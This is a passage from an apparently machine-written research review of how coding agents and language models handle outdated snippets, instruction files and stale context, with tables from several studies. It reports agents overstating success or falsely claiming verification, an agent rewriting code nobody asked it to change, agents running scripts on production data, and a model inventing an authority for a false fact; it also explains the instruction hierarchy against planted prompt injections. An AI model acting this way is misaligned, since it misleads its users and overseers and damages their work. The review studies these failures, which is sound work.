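The best hint about stronger models comes from two earlier pilot experiments, in which the task often named the library, function or version that the programmer wanted. Strong models then followed the task when snippets conflicted with it. Weng and colleagues give no figures for these pilots and don't name the strong models, so the pilots can't show how much capability mattered. The results fit the earlier finding that large models switched answers almost every time a prompt stated when a document had stopped applying. In both cases, the prompt contained the information that determined the right answer, which Weng and colleagues deliberately removed in the main experiment.

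### Why capability cannot separate identical prompts

A prompt with a code snippet stays the same when the function later changes, so even a very capable model cannot tell whether the snippet is outdated, and its applicability gap is zero. Its average performance depends on how often such snippets are outdated.

Let $p$ be the probability that the snippet is outdated, given everything in the prompt. Let $f$ be how often the model follows the snippet, and $r$ the chance that it writes a correct call when it doesn't. If following a current snippet always works and following an old one never does, then

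$$\text{accuracy} = f(1-p) + (1-f)\,r$$

The model does best by always following the snippet when $1-p$ is greater than $r$ and never when it is smaller. Each model made only one correct call without a snippet, so $r$ is about 6%. At that value, the model does better by following the snippet unless more than about 94% of snippets are outdated.

This threshold is much higher than the 31% for the medical documents that Llama labeled superseded, because a model that rejects an old snippet has nothing to use in its place. A doctor's question may have two plausible answers, so doubt about one favours the other, whereas an unfamiliar function could take almost any list of arguments.

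Real rates seem to be far below either threshold, since the surveys of instruction files found only about 1% to 2% of code names and file paths to be outdated or wrong. Snippets from a neglected search index could be outdated more often. But if 2% of snippets were outdated, a model that always followed them would be right 98% of the time, yet it would get every case wrong in a test made only of outdated snippets. The high rates of old-form calls are therefore not evidence of poor judgment.

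When few snippets are outdated, declining to write the call is rarely worthwhile. At a rate of 2%, the developer would lose 98 good calls to avoid two bad ones. The developer loses less if the model writes the call and adds a comment warning that it hasn't checked the function's current form. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer loses an hour to each unexpected outdated call and that a warning always prevents this. At the same 2% rate, the warning saves an average of 1.2 minutes per call, which is longer than it takes to read a short comment. The benefit would shrink if every call carried the same comment and developers stopped reading them.

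A stronger model might be better at choosing when to warn that code may be out of date. For example, it may warn more often about internal helper functions, which change more often than well-known public ones. This would improve its guesses across many snippets, but it still couldn't determine whether a particular one was out of date.

### How memory and clues can still help

Knowledge from training can raise $r$, at least for public code. The only function that either model called correctly without a snippet was `Session.get`, from the widely used requests library, and Weng and colleagues suggest that the models had learned it in training. Even so, Qwen switched to the old form when it was given the old version, while gpt-4.1-mini did not. Qwen's failure shows that knowledge from training doesn't always keep a model from following outdated code, but one function is too few to rank the two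 models.

A clue elsewhere in the context can change $p$. In their tests of implied changes, Chao and colleagues invented the users, so the models couldn't have learned about the changes in training. The larger Qwen3.5 model's lead over the smaller one therefore suggests that it made better use of the later message.

But size alone wasn't enough. When asked directly, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters recognized only 6.5% of changes in which both messages concerned the same fact, compared with 36% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. Llama's task should have been easier, because the researchers had removed some irrelevant conversations to fit its shorter context window. In the Qwen models, correct answers to ordinary requests tended to coincide with relatively more attention to the newer conversation, especially in the middle layers, though this doesn't prove that the attention caused the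 correct answers.

Extra text can also make a clue harder to use. In one test in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, a search returned invented facts along with later updates. On questions with both an old and a new statement, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 26% to 12% when the search returned about 34 statements instead of four. Both versions were present each time, so a missing update doesn't explain the drop. The paper suggests repeating such tests with unfamiliar names to separate the effect of age from that of common knowledge.

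### Do models say that they could not check?

Weng and colleagues' prompt demanded code without explanation, so the models had little chance to give a warning. Experiments without this restriction give some idea of what models do when they can say more.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used about 10,000 invented facts. Some concerned events after the model's training ended, so the model had no knowledge to compare them with. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. A reader could then tell where the claim came from, but not that nobody had checked it. The prompt put each fact inside a marked section, which made the source easy to name.

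Versions of the model that the researchers had further trained to act on the marked facts cited the prompt less often. In one answer, such a version made up an authority for the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether more capable models name their sources more reliably.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, compared models of different strength on work that the models couldn't fully test. The researchers gave coding agents 102 bugs to fix in ten Python projects and deliberately introduced faults into the working environment. Three of the faults were *verification limits*, which let an agent edit the code but interfere with testing: the agent can't read the project's tests, the Python installation is damaged, or the system that runs the agent's commands stops working after the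 agent has made an edit.

Each agent had up to 80 steps. To finish, it submitted a short form with a summary, a yes-or-no field for whether it had verified the repair, and a reason if it hadn't. Chen and colleagues counted the ending as appropriate if the agent submitted the form and marked the work unverified.

The next table gives the results for 260 runs per model with these three faults. The first column of numbers shows how many bugs each model fixed in runs without faults, as a measure of its capability. The last column shows the remaining runs, in which the agent finished without marking its work as unverified.

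| Model | Bugs fixed, no fault | Marked unverified | Hit a run limit | Finished without that mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 60% | 4% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 45% | 0% | 55% |
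| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 59% | 1% | 40% |

Capability was a poor predictor of how often a model marked its work unverified. The rank correlation between that rate and the number of bugs fixed is only 0.17, which means little with eight models. Qwen3-Coder 30B fixed the fewest bugs but had the second-highest rate, well above that of the larger model in its family. The two GPT models had nearly the same rate as each other, as did the two Gemini models.

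Claude Haiku and Kimi scored low partly because they kept working until they ran out of steps. But even of the runs they finished, they marked only 25% and 20% as unverified, compared with 45% to 64% for the other six models. Habits learned in training seem a more likely explanation than programming skill, since both models fixed more bugs than either Qwen model.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean good judgment either, because an agent that marked all its work unverified would score 100% on this test. Qwen3-Coder 30B may have done this to some extent. It marked 59% of its runs unverified, but only 51% had produced sufficient evidence of the fault under Chen and colleagues' rules.

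The type of fault mattered more than most differences between models. Agents marked 79% of runs unverified when the system that runs commands had failed, 37% when the Python installation was damaged, and only 12% when they couldn't read the tests. An agent that can't read the tests can presumably still write and run its own check, and may reasonably call the repair verified. Some agents also hadn't noticed the fault by the time they finished.

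So the runs in the last column of the table don't all contain false claims. Across a wider set of conditions, including runs with no fault, agents claimed verification 5,674 times. Chen and colleagues' audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17, and left the rest unresolved. It resolved too few to estimate how often agents falsely say they have checked.

Giving agents a tool to hand the task to a person helped mainly when the failure was obvious. When the command system had failed, the share of runs that ended appropriately, which now included handovers, rose from 79% to 98%. The share rose only from 12% to 15% when the tests were unreadable, and it stayed at 37% when the installation was damaged.

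In runs where a fault blocked the repair itself, agents nearly always named the obstacle in their handover notes, but 36% of the notes only partly covered what the agent had done, what remained and what it had verified. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the notes, including its own, without seeing which model had written them.

Models probably warn about outdated snippets less often than Chen and colleagues' agents warned about these faults. Those agents saw a command or a file fail, and then had to answer a direct question about verification. An old function definition produces no error when a model reads it, and most prompts don't ask whether the model has confirmed that the definition is current.

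In ordinary work, too, agents often seem to claim more than they have established. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that should have created them. The user discovered this when the same errors came back.

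The 37% covers all the agents together, so it doesn't show whether stronger ones report more honestly. But a strong model can help find false claims afterwards. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the records of the work and a guide to common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed claims and false alarms, compared with about 80% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. This kind of check can catch an agent that falsely says it ran a test, but it can't reveal that a snippet is outdated if the records contain only that version.

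## Do coding agents check outdated instructions against the code?

Coding agents rarely check an outdated instruction before they use it, even when a single command would show them the current code. In the most direct experiment, they usually tried an outdated file path and discovered that it was wrong when it failed. They found the right path within a few steps and left the instruction file unchanged. The stronger of the two models reported the problem to the user more often, but it used the outdated paths at least as often as the weaker one.

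An agent can miss an outdated line because it wouldn't recognize the fault even if it checked, or because it doesn't check unless something makes it. The models that saw only an old code snippet had nothing to check it against, so neither ability nor a habit of checking could help them. An agent in a real project can open files and run tests, but it may still follow the outdated line after finding a conflict. In Xu and Wu's trials, Claude Code typically pointed out that the code used `logging` and then wrote `print` anyway.

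### Three outdated lines from real projects

Mehtiyev and colleagues searched public repositories for lines in instruction files that had been correct until somebody moved the code. They wanted lines that tell an agent to do something, in active projects with working tests, and found three.

One is the pyflow test command, which refers to a test folder that no longer exists. Another, in a Python tool called cog, refers to a source file whose contents have moved to another file. The line in aghub, a Rust project, is part of a procedure for adding a component and gives a location for the new code that is out of date because that folder has also moved. A second instruction file in aghub already gives the new location.

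The researchers planted 22 small bugs in the three projects that the projects' own tests could catch. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix each bug with three versions of the instruction file: one with the outdated line, one with the line corrected, and one without it. Each model attempted every combination of bug and file version five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The prompt contained only a bug report, and Claude Code loaded the instruction file automatically.

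The table shows how many runs used the outdated path, counting any command that ran, read or wrote something there.

| Instruction | Outdated line left | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The rows differ mainly because the tasks required different things. Every pyflow fix ends with running the tests, so the agents needed a test command, and they took the one in the file. Sonnet copied the full command in 35 of its 40 runs.

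In aghub, the agents' choice of folder depended on the bug report. Half of the reports mentioned only a problem with the agent descriptors, the code whose location the procedure specifies. With these reports, the agents went to the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs. The other reports named the broken function and its current module. With these, Haiku usually searched for the function's name and went to the outdated folder in only 4 of 20 runs, while Sonnet still went there in 12 of 20.

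None of the cog tasks required the file that the outdated line names. The agents found the faulty file within two calls, using the bug report, a directory listing or a test run. The result of zero therefore shows only that the outdated line did no harm when the task gave the agents no reason to use it, not that agents recognize outdated code locations.

The experiment used only one project for each kind of instruction, so it can't show whether outdated test commands are generally riskier than outdated code locations. But an outdated instruction about a step most tasks share, such as running the tests, has more chances to mislead an agent.

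Deleting the outdated line worked less well than correcting it. In aghub, agents without the line still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, because they guessed its name from how the code was organized. In pyflow, Sonnet needed as many tool calls without the outdated line as with it, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

Agents mentioned the instruction file before first using an outdated path in only 2 of 133 runs, and they never reopened the file to reread the line. Someone reading the record of such a run would have trouble seeing where the wrong path came from.

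### How the weaker and the stronger model compared

Haiku is the smaller and cheaper of the two models, which belong to the same generation. The next table compares them in the runs with the outdated line. Where a cell has two figures, the second comes from runs with the corrected line. Tool calls and tokens are per-task medians, averaged over the tasks.

| Measure | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
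| Used the outdated test command | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Used the outdated procedure | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Used the outdated code location | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Fixed the bug, all cases | 120 of 122 | 122 of 122 |
| Tool calls, test command | 16.0 / 18.2 | 7.8 / 5.8 |
| Tool calls, procedure | 12.4 / 11.2 | 7.9 / 6.8 |
| Tool calls, code location | 7.5 / 7.3 | 5.3 / 5.5 |
| Tokens, test command | 536,000 / 648,000 | 195,000 / 152,000 |
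| Tokens, procedure | 542,000 / 493,000 | 294,000 / 249,000 |
| Tokens, code location | 222,000 / 220,000 | 157,000 / 162,000 |
| Found the right place after using the outdated path | 59 of 62 | 71 of 71 |
| Named the outdated path in the final report | 4 of 62 | 17 of 71 |
| Corrected the file or suggested it | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet used the outdated paths slightly more often than Haiku, mainly because of the aghub reports that named the function. But it fixed the same bugs with fewer tool calls in every case. Both models fixed almost all the bugs, so these tasks were too easy to show how a difference in programming skill might matter.

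Sonnet made about two more calls per run with the outdated test command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. This is the only difference in effort the experiment detected, and it is tentative because it is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much for a firm estimate. Its results are compatible with the outdated test command leading to anything from 18 fewer calls per task to 9 more.

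After using an outdated path, the agents found the right place in 130 of 133 runs, typically within two calls of the first wrong one, though Haiku took about four in aghub. In 98 of those runs, they found it by searching the repository. The agents could evidently discover that a path was outdated, but they used this ability only after the path had failed.

Whether Sonnet told the user about the missing test folder depended on when it ran the outdated command. In the 20 pyflow runs with a specific bug report, it usually ran the command to check its own fix, and it told the user about the folder in 17 of them. In the 20 runs with a vague report, it ran the command earlier, to reproduce the bug, and never mentioned the folder.

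No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and no final report suggested correcting the outdated line. In 22 of its 120 final reports for the aghub project, Haiku did mention that the instruction file was out of date in other ways, and it often added that it had left the file alone because it wasn't part of the bug.

### What agents do after reading documentation

The planted bugs were small, and agents may behave differently in ordinary work. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) analysed records of 557 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. Of the 94,813 recorded events, 3,033 were interactions with documentation, such as searching, reading or editing a file. Instruction files accounted for 35% of these interactions, plans and notes for the agents' own use for 25%, and reference pages on how to call particular functions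 for about 1%.

Gao and Chen looked for cases in which an agent read a document and then ran a test or a build, which they defined as validating its work against the document. They found none. They probably counted only tests and builds that came directly after the reading, because agents did run a test within three events of consulting documentation 0.5% of the time. The rate at other points in the same sessions was 2.2%. The difference remained after they adjusted for the stage of the work, session length and agent type.

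An agent that runs a test after reading a document checks whether its code works, but not necessarily whether the document is still correct. Opening the code that the document describes would show whether the document is outdated. Gao and Chen put that action in a different category, together with editing the code, and counted 75 such events. Some of these may have been checks, but the category doesn't separate agents that were verifying a claim from agents that were just continuing with the task.

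The study also can't show why an agent read a file, so the researchers dropped purpose from their analysis. A record of tool calls doesn't show when a model compares a document with code already in its context, or when a program loads an instruction file at the start of a session, which is how the outdated lines reached the agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment. The study didn't compare models of different strength. It also didn't determine which documents were outdated, so a low rate of checking could simply mean that most documents gave no cause for doubt.

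In the experiment, agents recovered from the outdated paths by reading the code, and agents in the sessions also turned to code more often than documentation when something went wrong. After a failed test, a failed build or a tool error, the agent's first response was to read code in 31% of 2,034 cases and to read documentation in 5%.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Every check takes time, so an agent that verified each line of its instructions would waste much of its effort. Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of text is outdated, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is, and $c$ the cost of a check that always detects the fault. Without a check, the average loss is $pL$. With one, the agent pays $c$ every time and avoids the loss. Checking therefore pays when

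$$pL > c$$

or, put differently, when $p$ is greater than $c/L$.

With the pyflow test command, Sonnet lost about two tool calls, so $L = 2$. Listing the test folder before running the command would take one call, so $c = 1$. The check saves calls on average only if the chance that the command is outdated exceeds one half. Surveys suggest that roughly 2% of the paths in instruction files are wrong. At that rate, a check would take one call and save an average of 0.04.

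On these figures, the agents were right to run the command without checking it first, because a failed command does little harm and reveals the fault. But the calculation assumes that the agent notices the failure, and the pyflow command made that difficult. In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated line, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair ran no tests. In 16 runs, Haiku made the failure even harder to notice by discarding the error message.

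Every Sonnet run still ended with a working repair. With a harder bug, an agent might wrongly treat a bad repair as having passed the tests and hand it over. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk raised the average loss from an outdated command to 100 calls. At the same 2% rate, $pL$ would be 2 calls, and the check would be worth making.

By the same arithmetic, the case for correcting the line is stronger. Once the command has failed, the agent knows that it is outdated. Changing the line would take about one call and save about two in every later session that runs those tests. This wasn't part of the bug report, and some developers may not want agents to edit their own instructions. The agent could still have mentioned the line in its final report with almost no extra work, but it didn't in 112 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path.

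### Facts that change while the agent is working

Part of an agent's context comes from its own earlier reading, which can also go out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads the settings of an online shop, where orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. The threshold then drops to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order doesn't qualify, because the old reading is still in its context.

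Such errors can do far more harm than a failed test command. Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, tested this for Backslash Security, a company that sells security software for coding agents. The company benefits if agents look unsafe, but Rapoport published the design and the counts, and scored the files the agents produced, not what they said about their work.

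In each run, Claude Code first read a configuration file. Rapoport then changed a fact in the project without telling the agent and asked it for a routine action that depended on that fact. He ran each of four scenarios 12 times per model. In control runs without the change, no agent wrote a wrong value. The table shows how often the agents acted on the outdated fact.

| What changed | Error counted | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
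|---|---|---|---|
| The project began to require authentication | Wrote a production configuration without it | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| A new secret key replaced a leaked one | Wrote the old key into a script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The database moved to a new address | Wrote the old address into the code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| A switch of branch pointed a cleanup script at production data | Ran the script on production data | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

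Opus is the stronger and more expensive model, but it was safer only in some scenarios. It made 28 errors in 48 runs and Sonnet made 31. The difference on the database address is too large to be chance, but the difference on the cleanup script could be chance. Sonnet avoided the key error in 8 runs by writing a script that looks up the current key each time the script runs, so it can't contain an outdated key, whether or not the model suspects a change. In the other 4 runs, Sonnet wrote no script and asked first.

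In seven runs, Opus reread the configuration file just before it was going to run the cleanup script, saw that the setting now pointed to production, and didn't run it. In the other five, it ran the script on production data, then read the file and restored the data from the project's saved history. This worked because the test's "databases" were small text files in the repository, unlike a real production database.

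Under the rule for when to check, rereading the file is clearly worthwhile here. If rereading takes ten seconds and restoring a production database takes eight hours (both invented figures), then $c/L$ is 10/28,800, and checking is worthwhile when the chance that the setting has changed is greater than about 1 in 2,900. The agent also had reason to suspect a change, since the request began by asking it to note the current branch.

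These failures are mostly due to habit, since both models can easily read a short file and Opus did so in some runs but not others. Claude Code prevents one version of the mistake by blocking the agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it. That safeguard never applied in these scenarios, because the agent read a value in one file and then used it in another or ran a script. The rates come from one company's scenarios and one version of Claude Code, with only 12 runs per cell.

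*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that models about equally able to detect a tool's error differed greatly in whether they acted on that ability. In the study, 14 models solved arithmetic problems with a program that sometimes returned an altered result. The four GPT models answered 85% to 94% of the problems correctly without the program. When the program returned a slightly altered number, they gave that number as their answer to 49% to 60% of the problems they had solved unaided. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on only 7%, although its unaided accuracy was nearly the same as that of the best GPT model.

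In that study, the effect of model size depended on the tool. When the researchers altered web search results, often by inserting an answer that had once been correct, the larger model of each pair adopted the altered answer less often. In the arithmetic test, GPT-OSS 120B adopted the altered number slightly more often than GPT-OSS 20B (58% compared with 55%). Telling the models to verify the results reduced errors with every tool, further evidence that part of the problem is habit.

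In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of models on changes made midway through a programming task. They stopped each agent partway, saved its state, and let it continue twice from that point, once with a change to the project or the task and once without. A run succeeded only if it passed every check that applied at the end.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 17 systems, succeeded in 67% of the runs without a change and 25% of those with one. The stronger models succeeded more often after a change, but they did not keep a much larger share of the successes they had without one. Astra kept 30%, while Kimi K2.6, which succeeded in only 21% of the unchanged runs, kept 35%. All but the two weakest systems kept between 21% and 35%.

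Part of the drop may come from the changed tasks being harder, because they add requirements. The scenarios closest to outdated context are a group of ten in which the agent has evidence about an earlier state of the project and must gather fresh evidence before it edits the code or declares the work finished. All 17 systems scored zero on these, at each of the nine points where the change could occur. Because one missed check fails the whole run, the scores don't indicate how close the agents came to passing or whether stronger models came closer.

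### When agents check and still miss the fault

Agents test their own code, but those tests often fail to reveal mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when nobody else checks an agent's work. Their experiment used code that was never correct, so it does not directly test how agents handle outdated documents. The two cases are similar, though, because in both the agent relies on something in the project that nobody has marked as wrong.

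The researchers, who work at Amazon, turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 programming requests. An agent receives one request at a time, in a new conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check whether each submission is correct. The agent never learns the result, and it receives the next request whether or not its work passed.

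Ten models completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 67% of its chains, while Opus 4.8, the oldest of the four Claude models, completed 39%.

To measure the effect of building on an undetected mistake, Cuadron and Gupta checked how often the very next request failed. They counted only failures in that request's own tests, so an old error that remained wasn't counted again. For this comparison, they used runs in which each chain was a single conversation. The table shows the failure rates.

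| Model | After verified work | After an undetected mistake | Requests after a mistake, retried on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |

Cuadron and Gupta conclude that better models fail less often on verified code, but that unverified code raises the failure rate of all models by a similar amount. In the first two columns, the increase ranges from 13 to 24 percentage points, with no sign that it is smaller for stronger models.

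But some of that increase arises because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. The last column corrects for this by comparing each model with itself on the same requests, starting from the developers' own code. After this correction, the increase is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The increase may therefore be smaller for the stronger models after all, but the data are too imprecise to settle it, with 95% confidence intervals of −2 to 20 points for Fable 5 and 12 to 27 for Kimi K3.

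The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Yet submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The agents mostly wrote tests for what they had built, so if they misunderstood the request, their tests could contain the same misunderstanding.

This comparison understates the value of testing. When an agent's own tests reveal an error, the agent usually fixes it before submitting, so neither figure includes it. Some of the remaining failures also weren't the agent's fault. When a model re-examined the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests, about a sixth, to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it.

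The clearest evidence about ability comes from a separate test in which the ten models reviewed finished code. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. The models were right 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

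Weak checks of this kind change the rule for when checking pays. If a check detects a fault with probability $d$, it is worth making only when

$$pdL > c$$

A reviewer that accepts 77% to 95% of wrong code has a $d$ of 0.05 to 0.23, so its checks are at most about a quarter as useful as perfect ones, and false alarms make them less useful still. For an outdated path or setting, $d$ is close to 1, because the agent only has to look at the folder or reread the file. The poor results in code review therefore don't mean that agents would be poor at checking an instruction file.

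An outside check helped even when agents were told only that verification had failed. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes in one attempt after this message. The next request failed in 3% to 12% of cases when the repair had worked and in 23% to 31% when it hadn't. Some of that difference probably arises because the repaired mistakes were easier to begin with.

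## Why do models follow a document they have noticed is wrong, and which instructions change that?

Models often follow a document they have noticed is out of date because they can detect a conflict without knowing which source to follow. Instructions in the prompt often settle this. In the clearest experiment, coding agents followed an outdated instruction file over the code in nine out of ten choices. After the researchers added one sentence giving the code precedence, the agents followed the code in about nine out of ten. Telling two small models to follow the document had the opposite effect, roughly doubling the number of correct answers they abandoned. General advice to be careful helped only some models.

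### One added sentence reversed what two agents did

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a passing set of tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The existing code consistently follows one set of conventions, and the instruction file asks for another. To add the feature, the agent has to make four or five choices, such as whether to use `print` or `logging`, or how to store amounts of money. There are 16 kinds of choice, and each occurs in both directions. For example, `print` is the outdated convention in some projects and `logging` in others, so a model's general preference for one style can't explain the results.

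The researchers tested Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice with an extra sentence and twice without it, for 320 runs in all. The prompt contained only the feature request, which didn't mention conventions.

The sentence was in the user-level instruction file, which is stored outside any one project and applies to all of a developer's projects. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

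Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, 658 of 720 (91.4%) matched the code.

| Measure | Claude Code, without → with the sentence | Codex CLI, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 → 80 of 80 |
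| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 → 0 | 20 of 80 → 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 → 80 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed that CLAUDE.md conflicted with the code. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", so it had compared the two and concluded that the code was wrong. It followed CLAUDE.md in 86.4% of its choices overall, but in fewer than half of those about money and configuration.

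Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it changed the existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu restored each project's original tests after every run, and the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites. In one project, the agent followed the file and replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain strings, so the original tests could no longer import the enumeration.

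The added sentence both gives the code precedence and requests a report, and no run tested either part alone. The request for a report may by itself have led Codex CLI to compare the file and the code more closely. That explanation is less likely for Claude Code, which already reported the conflict in all but one run but hardly ever followed the code until the sentence was added.

### Do models rank the file above the code?

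Xu and Wu explain the behaviour by how the instruction file and the code reach the model. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line, but it is phrased as a command. Claude Code puts the whole instruction file into a user message and adds that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also uses a user message and labels the content as instructions, but without the emphasis. The model receives the code as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file.

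Developers train models to give system and user messages priority over tool output. This *instruction hierarchy* protects against instructions that attackers plant in tool output. If a web page contains an instruction to ignore the user, the agent should treat it as information about the page and continue its task. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. On this account, an outdated line about `print` ranks as an instruction, above the code that contradicts it, which is only information.

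From this explanation, Xu and Wu correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence that also ranked as an instruction would reverse the outcome. But a simpler explanation predicts the same results. A model might assume that written rules express what a team wants, wherever it reads them, and follow the code instead when the user says that the code counts for more.

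An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to keep the wording of the outdated line and change how either that line or the current code reaches the agent. For example, the line could appear in an ordinary document the agent opens, or the user could paste the current code into the request. Xu and Wu didn't vary either of these. They did show that an agent can follow the file without Claude Code's emphatic wording, since Codex CLI lacks that wording and followed the file even more often.

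An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), gave coding agents a project standard with ten rules, and existing code that contradicted either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted, even when it required worse practice. For example, it required storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, while the existing code used whole cents. A model's general sense of good programming would have favoured the code in such cases, so it can't explain why the agents followed the standard there.

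The standard was a file called STYLE.md in the project folder, and the agents probably opened it themselves. If so, both the standard and the code reached them as tool output, so they can't have preferred the standard because it came in a higher-ranked message. But the tasks seem to have told the agents to reread the standard, and that instruction from the user presumably gave it some authority. Mohammadi and colleagues don't establish whether the agents preferred the standard because of its authority, because it was prose rather than code, or because of the order in which they read the files.

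The 39 trials included three models of different strength running in the same agent program, and all three followed the standard every time. Because the results didn't vary, they can't show whether the stronger models were any less influenced by the standard, but they give no evidence that strength alone was enough to stop a model from following it.

Stronger models did behave differently in the same study when a required fact was missing altogether. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted the files that held values the agents needed, then recorded whether the agent said it couldn't proceed. In Claude Code, Opus said so in 8 of 8 trials, Fable in 6 of 8, Sonnet in 2 of 8 and Haiku in 1 of 8. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never said so in 8 trials, so general strength doesn't fully explain the results. An agent has an obvious reason to stop when a file is missing, but not when it has an outdated standard to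 follow.

### What if the file is right and the code is behind?

Suppose a team decides to replace `print` with `logging` and updates its instruction file before changing the old modules. The file now describes what the team wants, and the code is out of date. An agent that writes `logging` and mentions that the existing modules still use `print` has done what the team hoped for.

Claude Code did this in Xu and Wu's experiment, except that the researchers had decided the file was the outdated source. The feature requests gave the agent no clue about which source was newer. The code's consistency was weak evidence that the code was current, since a project halfway through a change would usually contain some of each convention. But if the team had decided on a change yesterday and recorded it only in the file, the project would look the same as one with an outdated file. Obeying the file and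 reporting the conflict was defensible, because the user could then settle the question and correct a few new lines if necessary.

Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to defend. The agent made a large change that nobody had requested, usually without saying that the file and the code disagreed. If the file was out of date, the change also damaged working code across several modules.

The added sentence doesn't help an agent work out which source is current. It replaces a policy of trusting the file with a policy of trusting the code. Let $q$ be the share of conflicts in which the code is right. If agents behave the same way whichever source is right, the share of correct choices without the sentence is

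$$0.901(1-q) + 0.042q$$

and with the sentence it is

$$f(1-q) + 0.914q$$

where $f$ is how often the agents still follow the file. Xu and Wu's results put $f$ somewhere between 0 and 0.086, so the two policies are equally good when $q$ is about one half. The sentence is worth adding if the code is right in more than half of the conflicts that a developer's agents meet.

None of these studies measured $q$. Xu and Wu describe three real conflicts, two in Supabase's repository and one in Codex CLI's own. In the Codex CLI case, an instruction file included, for 24 days, an instruction for agents to update a deleted document. In all three cases, the maintainers later changed the file to match the code. But Xu and Wu chose these cases as examples of outdated files, so they provide little evidence of how often the code is outdated instead.

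The answer also depends on whether a line is a rule, such as "run the tests before you commit", or a description of the code, such as a statement that the team uses `print` for progress messages. An agent can check a description against the modules, but existing code rarely contradicts a rule about how to work. Xu and Wu, who draw this distinction, suggest that developers train models to tell the two apart and check the descriptions. That would help with lines that clearly describe the code, but "Use print()" could be either a description or a decision, and the agent can't always tell from the grammar.

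To measure the harm from each situation, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents the same kinds of decisions under three conditions and counted how often the new code used the better practice.

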